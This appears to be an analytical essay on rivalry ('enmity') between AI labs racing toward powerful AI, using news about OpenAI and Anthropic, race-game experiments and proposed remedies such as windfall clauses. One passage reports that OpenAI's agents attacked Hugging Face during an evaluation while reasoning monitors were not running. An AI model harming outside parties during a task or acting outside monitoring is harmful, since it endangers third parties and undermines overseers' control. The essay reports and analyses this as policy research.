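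The two companies have since behaved as companies selling similar products normally do. They have copied each other's priorities. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to models that reason step by step after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, and OpenAI put more resources into its own coding tool when Anthropic's took off in late 2025. In June 2026 they filed papers for share sales a week apart, and OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars.

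Some of their quarrels are more personal. In February 2026, Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements deceptive. At a summit in India that month, the prime minister asked the executives on stage to hold hands for a photograph, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, refused to hold each other's. Also in February, Anthropic objected to military uses of AI such as autonomous lethal weapons, and the Trump administration cut ties with it. Murgia writes that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In March, Amodei accused Altman of exploiting the dispute.

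In September 2026 the companies argued over credit for a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents on it, while a mathematician working with a collaborator from Anthropic had been close to a solution. This dispute seems to have been more about rank than the others were, because a proof earns little money directly, although the publicity could help sell a model.

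None of these quarrels shows how either man would compare the other's safe success with a disaster. In *How to think about the AI gods*, which draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, VandeHei (2026) writes that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman and believes he must reach powerful AI before reckless people do. He says it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. A former Anthropic researcher similarly told Murgia that part of the reason for the race was "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". Both accounts describe distrust at least as much as enmity.

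Enmity also seems to have varied within OpenAI. After its directors fired Altman in November 2023, they briefly spoke with Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. They would hardly have considered this if they had thought an Anthropic victory would be terrible. Many employees were furious when they heard about it, though their anger could have come from loyalty to Altman as easily as from hostility to Anthropic.

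Anthropic's treatment of OpenAI as a customer is a little more evidence of the size of its enmity. In August 2025 it stopped OpenAI from using Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. But it still allowed access for evaluation and safety work, according to *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

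Anthropic thus made it harder for OpenAI to compete but not to work on safety. A lab with an enmity of 1 would have no reason to care about a rival's safety, so the exception for safety work suggests an enmity below 1. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave up little by making the exception and would have looked bad if it had refused.

### Anthropic's policy on pausing

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to halt or withhold its models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said it made the change because of competitive pressure and a lack of faith in one-sided pledges.

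A lab with low enmity could adopt the same policy, so the policy doesn't prove that Anthropic would rather risk disaster than lose, though critics could read it that way. Suppose that a pause by one lab lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, because its rivals carry on. If the lab is far ahead, the pause might raise its rivals' chance of a safe win by two points, and the lab would pause at any enmity below 0.5. If the lab is level with its rivals, their chance might rise by 20 points, and the lab would refuse to pause at any enmity above 0.05.

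The change suggests that Anthropic's effective enmity is above zero. A lab that didn't care who won, and trusted its rivals to be careful, would accept any pause that reduced the risk, whether or not it was ahead. Commercial pressure could also explain the change, since a lab without a lead may lose customers and investors when it pauses.

### Support for a slower pace

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, Altman agreed with him the same day, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Amodei offered outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in Anthropic's offices, with access mostly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too, and that selling shares to the public that year would be "ill-advised"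 because of growing concern about safety.

The heads of leading labs had agreed in public before. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI later backed Pacing the Frontier, an initiative to have the United States lead an international system for slowing AI development when necessary.

These endorsements are weak evidence of low enmity, because even bitter enemies can want a joint slowdown. In the pause-or-race game, each developer prefers a joint pause to a joint race at any enmity below 2. A lab's unilateral restraint would be much better evidence, because the lab would be risking defeat.

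The postponed share sale comes closest to unilateral restraint, but OpenAI may not have given up much by postponing it. The company's chief financial officer had told employees a month earlier that the sale could come as early as 2027, and the delay does not slow any research.

Musk's company also sells computing power to Anthropic, for about $1.25 billion a month. A bitter enemy would not usually supply a rival with what it needs to win, though a high enough price could outweigh the enmity. Suppose Musk values the difference between his own safe win and a disaster at $1 trillion, and a year's sales shift two percentage points of the chance of a safe win from his company to Anthropic. The sales then earn him $15 billion and cost him *e* × $20 billion, where *e* is his enmity, so they are worthwhile if *e* is below 0.75. On these invented numbers, the contract rules out only very high enmity.

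There were few new limits on the race by the end of November 2026, since neither the White House Accord nor the US–China talks in Shenzhen restricted the speed of development.

Some critics think the labs want to slow down because it would be profitable. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that customers can easily switch chatbots, so each new model attracts a competitor's customers, the competitor has to spend heavily on a better one, and nobody gets to enjoy the profits. The companies would all gain from a truce, but antitrust law forbids one, and cheap Chinese models would take the market anyway. On this account, fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to remove both obstacles.

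Doctorow gives a plausible reason why labs might want a truce, but this doesn't show that their leaders are insincere about the danger, since a slowdown could be both profitable and necessary. Altman said in July that it would be hard to slow the industry without breaking antitrust law or letting companies shape the rules in their own favour. If Doctorow is right, though, the labs' enmity towards one another may be fairly low, because a company that would be happy to share a market does not consider a competitor's success a catastrophe.

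IBTimes Australia also quotes two investors who doubt the executives' motives. Chamath Palihapitiya says Amodei's essay is a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic. Vinod Khosla strongly suspects that Musk's earlier call for a slowdown was an attempt to catch up. A follower can gain from a pause if it keeps working while the leader stops, so its support for a pause is even weaker evidence about its enmity than a leader's support is.

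### A race played for money

Unlike observers of real labs, experimenters can control the prize and the danger. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant.

In every round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split it.

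Only a company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner that had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30% chance.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of choices were unsafe.

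The main findings come from unplanned analyses. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In a simple analysis, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. But in a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect is much smaller and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind leads players to develop unsafely is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead more likely to make another. This may be partly because unsafe choices put them ahead.

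Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled how strategies spread through a population. In one strategy, called Conditionally Antisocial Safe, a player makes an unsafe choice in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Despite the name, this isn't spite, because a player who cared only about money would do the same. Against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe choice puts the player half a step ahead for the rest of the race, which wins the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that one choice carries a risk of only 10%.

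The game's prize fixes something close to enmity, so the game doesn't measure it. A participant who has earned 10 units from the rounds ends with 110 after a win, 10 after a loss and nothing after a setback. With these values, the formula for enmity gives (110 − 10)/(110 − 0), or 0.91. Participants therefore had strong financial reasons to want to win, whatever they felt about their opponents.

The comparison is also imperfect because a setback in the game hurts only the company that suffers it. At a 90% maximum risk, the model favours players who deliberately stay half a step behind. In a race towards very powerful AI, losing would not protect a company from the winner's setback.

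### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 340 of the human players with seven AI models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% and 33% for two Claude models, and up to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. The human players used a much wider range of strategies than any single model.

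Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive was anywhere from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the first extreme to the second raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas human players' own taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well language models follow the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Simulating a race between labs with language models would therefore mostly measure the choice of model and prompt, not how OpenAI feels about Anthropic.

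### Spite and group loyalty in paid contests

Other experiments show that some people will pay to do better than a rival. *Identity, Groups, and Social Preferences* (Kranton, Pease and colleagues, 2013) divided participants into groups, either by arbitrary criteria or by political party and opinions. More than 20% destroyed some of the total income, at a cost to themselves, to earn more than people outside their group. Independents behaved more selfishly and destructively towards outsiders only when the groups were political, while Democrats did so even when the groups were arbitrary.

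These participants wanted to come out ahead, so their behaviour shows concern for rank and not necessarily spite. In *The cost of a divided America*, Mill and Morgan tested for spite more directly by letting supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton reduce another person's payoff without affecting their own. They concluded that political division leads to destructive behaviour. But even slight ill will could lead someone to harm another person when their own payoff is unaffected, so the design detects spite better than it measures its strength.

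In contests where people spend money to win a prize, they often spend more than is profitable. One explanation is spite, meaning that they enjoy denying the prize to others. *Spite vs. risk* compares spite with dislike of risk, using an auction in which losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The two motives would lead to different bids, and spite fitted the results better.

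But overspending has other possible causes. Herrmann and Orzen (2008) point out in *The appearance of homo rivalis* that it is theoretically compatible with a concern for fairness. Sheremeta (2016) tested several explanations in an eight-part experiment and found support for those based on mistakes, the pleasure of winning and the wish to earn more than others, but impulsiveness mattered more than any of them. An impulsive executive might rush out a model without any particular feelings about the competitor.

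Group loyalty doesn't always make people more hostile to outsiders, since in some contests people compete harder against compatriots than against foreigners. Chowdhury (2025), in *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, notes that most experiments use artificial groups and relatively few study contests. These experiments are a poor guide to a split like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders used to work together.

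### From strangers to laboratories and states

If the heads of six labs were like six random participants in Kranton and colleagues' experiment, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one would pay to get ahead of a rival group. One could be enough to matter, because in the race model with publicly known capabilities, a single hostile follower makes the leader cut its precautions. But lab heads are not a random sample, because they chose a highly competitive career. They also answer to boards, lawyers and investors, who may restrain their impulses or add to the pressure to win.

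A bigger problem is that the stakes in these games are small. Someone who gives up a pound to beat a stranger has not shown that they would accept a 1% risk of dying to do so. The games can show that spite and concern for rank exist, but not how strong these motives are compared with the desire to avoid a global catastrophe, because no ethical experiment can include a real disaster.

States differ even more from the participants. A volunteer who loses an online race keeps the money from earlier rounds and never meets the opponent again. A government might expect to lose its independence if it is defeated. The tendency to react to an opponent's last move seems more likely to carry over, since governments and companies also watch what their rivals do. But officials have months to think and can talk to the other side, while the volunteers had two minutes per decision and could not communicate.

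Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the disaster in their experiment was not shared. A better experiment would make it hit both players. Suppose the winner got £10 and the loser £8, but a disaster left both with nothing. Someone who cared only about their own money and was neutral about risk would have an enmity of 0.2, and would accept up to a 20% risk of disaster to win rather than let the opponent win safely. If people accepted a 20% risk against a stranger but 30% against a supporter of the opposing party, hostility towards that party would account for the extra 0.1 of enmity.

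## Ways to lower enmity and what each would change

A developer would mind losing to a rival less if it shared in the winner's profits or if the winner could not use its AI against others. Both changes lower enmity. Evidence that a rival is careful leaves enmity unchanged, but it can slow a race by reducing distrust.

### What the measures act on

Suppose a company values its own safe win at 100 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 40 (*e* = 0.6), because it would lose profits worth 35 and fears abuses of power that it counts as a loss of 25. It also thinks the rival is 80% as safe as itself (*k* = 0.8). Its effective enmity, 1 − *k*(1 − *e*), is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. The table shows how three invented measures would change this.

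| Measure | Value of rival's safe win | *k* | Effective enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| The winner shares profits worth 20 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Limits on the winner's power remove 20 of the fear | 60 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Evaluators show that the rival is equally safe | 40 | 1 | 0.60 |
| All three | 80 | 1 | 0.20 |

Evaluators lower effective enmity by 0.08 on their own, but by 0.16 if the other two measures are already in place. Knowing that a rival will win safely matters more to a company that would accept that rival's victory.

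Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help AI companies cooperate, and some of them correspond to these measures. Two are high trust and low exposure. Exposure is how much a company loses if it cooperates and its rivals do not. A third condition, a large shared loss if everyone is careless, also lowers enmity.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe and others proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added it to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

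In their version, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to agreed causes and keeps the rest. If a firm's donation enmity, or dislike of this use of the money, is *e*_wc, its own safe win is worth 1 − τ*e*_wc to it, and a rival's is worth (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *e*_wc). Putting these values into the general formula for enmity gives

new enmity = *e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*e*_wc)

If a firm has an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of half the prize lowers the value of its own win from 1 to 0.8 and raises the value of its rival's win from 0.5 to 0.55. Its enmity falls to 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31. If the firm thought the donations were as bad as disaster (*e*_wc = 1), its enmity would stay at 0.5 whatever the pledge.

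The next table applies the model to two firms with an enmity of 0.5, μ = 2 and publicly known capabilities. The average payoff is scaled so that a firm's own safe win without a pledge is worth 1.

| Pledged share | Donation enmity | New enmity | Risk of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.28 | 13% | 0.672 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.31 | 15% | 0.575 |
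| All | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.800 |
| All | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |
| All | 0.6 | 0 | 0% | 0.400 |

At a donation enmity of 0.4, firms gain by pledging everything but lose slightly by pledging half. Half a pledge costs them money and still leaves a 15% risk of disaster, while a full pledge removes the risk. Firms gain from a full pledge if their donation enmity is below about 0.42.

Joining becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, because firms have little to lose by pledging their winnings if the race will probably end in disaster. With five firms and μ = 1, the risk of disaster without a clause is 67% and the average payoff is about 0.20. Each firm would then gain from a full pledge at any donation enmity up to 0.80, even if it liked the charities less than it liked its rivals. But this assumes that firms recognise the danger. A company that thinks the risk is 1% will see the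 clause mostly as a cost.

A promise by one firm helps its rival more than itself. Bova and colleagues do not work out the case where only one of two firms pledges half the prize, but their payoffs imply that if both firms have a donation enmity of 0.2, the pledge lowers the risk of disaster from 23% to 19%. The pledging firm's average payoff falls from 0.578 to 0.574, while its rival's rises to 0.669. If both pledge, each gets 0.672. So neither firm wants to go first, though each would follow the other. The paper's solution is a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects the firms that sign, but it lets any one firm block the contract, and a Chinese state project would be hard to sign up.

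### Whether the winner would pay

A windfall clause may be hard to enforce because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, the winner could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If developers think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of half the prize lowers enmity only as much as a fully trusted pledge of a quarter. In the example with a donation enmity of 0.4, enmity then falls to 0.42 instead of 0.31.

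A leader might also want to leave before the race is over. The paper's own conditions imply this, although it argues that firms would have no incentive to leave. With a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.4, a leader that stays in the clause gets 0.6. If the clause collapsed, it would get its own safety level, which is its lead divided by 0.5. It would therefore prefer a collapse whenever its lead is above 0.3, which happens in 72% of races at μ = 2. Most of these leaders are so far ahead that they would take full precautions anyway, so only the charities would lose. In the other cases, which are 16% of all races, the collapse would bring back a risk of up to 40%.

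Developers could make the promise more credible by handing over shares now instead of profits later. OpenAI has done something like this. Its nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. If the foundation's causes have a donation enmity of 0.4 for a rival whose enmity was 0.5, a stake of that size lowers the rival's enmity only to 0.475.

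OpenAI used to limit very large profits more strongly, by capping Microsoft's share at 100 times its initial investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap on investors' returns meant the company had no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. Because the cap would have taken nearly all of an enormous profit while leaving ordinary profits alone, it reduced the prize most in the case that matters for a race to very powerful AI. The restructuring of October 2025 removed it.

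### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter also says OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve beneficial AGI, which comes close to declaring zero enmity.

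In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. These conditions exclude most of the reasons to fear a rival's victory, since a safety-conscious winner would be unlikely to cause a disaster and a value-aligned one would not use its AI to dominate others. OpenAI would mainly give up profit and rank. If every developer made this promise and kept it, a trusted leader could take full precautions without worrying about being overtaken.

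It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that don't mention stepping aside, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes from this that the company will no longer do so. But omitting the promise from the new principles does not remove it from the charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in order to restructure, requires the company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The memorandum does not mention the promise itself, and it does not require OpenAI to notify the Attorney General before changing the charter's text.

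Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company in September to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe how it would carry it out. OpenAI says in its new principles that it will be open about when and why they change, so it is fair to expect a clear answer.

Even if the promise stands, it is unclear when it would apply. If "success" means being the first to build AGI, there may be no project that qualifies in a close race, since three labs could each have a 30% chance. If it means building AGI at all, several labs could qualify at once, including OpenAI, and the charter doesn't say which should stop competing.

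OpenAI would also have to decide that a competitor shared its values. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs race because they fear one another and each chief executive thinks he is the one who can be trusted with AI. A company with that view would rarely find a rival that qualified. OpenAI's directors considered a merger with Anthropic in 2023, but only after firing the chief executive, who soon returned.

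Investors would probably object too. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions this covers. If helping a rival counted as a business decision, shareholders' financial interests would be a reason against it.

The promise seems most likely to apply if a trusted lab is so far ahead that OpenAI has little chance of catching up. OpenAI's computing power could still help that lab, but a follower that far behind puts little pressure on the leader anyway. The promise is least likely to apply in a close race, where giving way would reduce the danger most.

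### Mergers and shared ownership

A merger removes a competitor and gives both sides the same prize. In the earlier example of a third lab joining the race, a merger would lower the risk of disaster from 53% back to 42%, if the merged lab is no more capable than an ordinary one.

The lab left outside a merger may find the merged company more frightening than either of the labs that formed it. If the merger raises enmity between the two remaining labs from 0.5 to more than about 0.69, the risk is higher than it was with three labs. A joint project between democratic countries could frighten China in the same way. A merger also leaves fewer companies able to resist an abuse of power by the winner, a danger to the public that the race model does not include.

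A merger that changed who controls OpenAI would need approval from its nonprofit board, which would have to give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting.

Cross-ownership, in which rivals own shares in each other, is less drastic. Suppose two companies care only about profit, the winner takes everything and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If each owns a share *x* of the other, its own win is worth 1 − *x* to it and its rival's is worth *x*. Enmity is then

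*e* = (1 − 2*x*)/(1 − *x*)

If two rival companies each owned 10% of the other, enmity would fall only from 1 to 0.89. It would fall to 0.67 if each owned 25%, and to 0.5 if each owned a third. Small investments between labs therefore do little to reduce enmity, and even large ones don't reduce it in an executive who mainly wants to be first or who fears what the other company would do.

### Sharing benefits and limiting power

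A winner could also share the AI itself. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. Altman says the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring.

How much sharing AGI lowers enmity depends on who is deciding whether to race. An employee of a losing lab would get the same personal AGI as everyone else and might not mind losing, but the lab's investors could still lose all their money. A foreign government might be glad of the medical advances but worry that the winner could cut off its access in a dispute. Its own copy of the model would reassure it more than an account on the winner's servers, but a copy is also easier for others to steal or misuse, so sharing copies could lower enmity while raising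 the risk of disaster.

Limits on what the winner may do with its AI address fear more directly. They lower enmity partly by making victory less valuable. Suppose a state values its own safe win at 100, its rival's at 40 and disaster at 0, which gives an enmity of 0.6. A rule that prevents any winner from coercing other states might lower the value the state places on its own win to 90 and raise the value it places on its rival's to 60, reducing enmity to 30/90, or 0.33. If the state thought the rule had only an even chance of surviving, whoever won, enmity would be 0.47.

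Limits on the winner are hard to enforce, as the windfall clause is, because the winner may be stronger than whoever enforces them. OpenAI promises in its charter not to help concentrate power unduly, but a rival that fears OpenAI has little reason to trust that promise. A limit is more credible if it takes effect before anyone wins, for example if several parties must approve any large use of the AI and none of them can remove the others.

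### Measures that reduce only distrust

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would have had access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses, and would have kept none of the data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the plan after it reached the contract stage.

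Such tests could have reduced distrust, but they would not have changed either company's preferences. They would also have excluded unreleased models, including the kind involved in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Both companies promised to admit outside evaluators, who could see more because they would work inside the labs.

Better information reduces distrust only when the rival deserves more trust than it gets. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' reasoning, did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. If an inspector had reported this to Anthropic, Anthropic would justifiably have worried more about losing. Inspection could still help by giving OpenAI a reason to fix the problem before anyone saw it.

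Altman and Brockman have also called for common safety standards, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The Turkish news report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, from Webtekno, says they proposed no way to enforce these standards. The standards would depend on a model's capability, which OpenAI favours measuring by how well the model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that this measure is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Competitors could therefore sincerely disagree about whether one of them had crossed a limit, which would create distrust.

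Tests can also reveal how capable a rival is, and in the 2013 model that knowledge sometimes makes a race more dangerous. Evaluators could limit this problem by reporting on a lab's precautions and keeping its capabilities confidential. By contrast, labs in Gan's model that publish all their research immediately have no lead to gain by rushing.

### Antitrust law

Most ways of lowering enmity are meant to make rivals compete less hard, and competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to do that. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver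 from antitrust law, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with an agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The companies want to coordinate because one that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. The plaintiffs also have a point, since companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on improving products while charging the same prices.

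Mergers, cross-ownership and profit-sharing between rivals probably carry the most legal risk, because they look most like ordinary ways of reducing competition. A windfall clause sends the money to outsiders, but it is still an agreement among competitors that weakens their reason to compete. OpenAI made its charter promise on its own, but carrying it out would require case-by-case agreements with rivals, and the stated purpose of those agreements would be to stop competing. Sharing warnings about dangerous models seems easiest to defend.

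Congress may protect only information sharing between AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let the companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The proposal could reduce distrust, but it would not let the companies share profits or agree to slow down. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver.

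### Friendship at home and hostility abroad

A common opponent may make it easier for American labs to cooperate. In his first essay on slowing down, Amodei proposed coordination among companies and called for widening the American lead over China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

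The race model suggests that lowering enmity between some labs can raise the risk of disaster if it increases their enmity with others. Take two American labs and one Chinese lab with μ = 1, publicly known capabilities and an enmity of 0.5 between every pair. The risk of disaster is 53%. If enmity between the American labs falls to 0.2, the risk falls to 46%. But if they become friendlier by uniting against China, and their enmity with the Chinese lab rises to 0.8, the risk rises to 61%. Their friendship lowers the risk only if their enmity with the Chinese lab stays below about 0.63.
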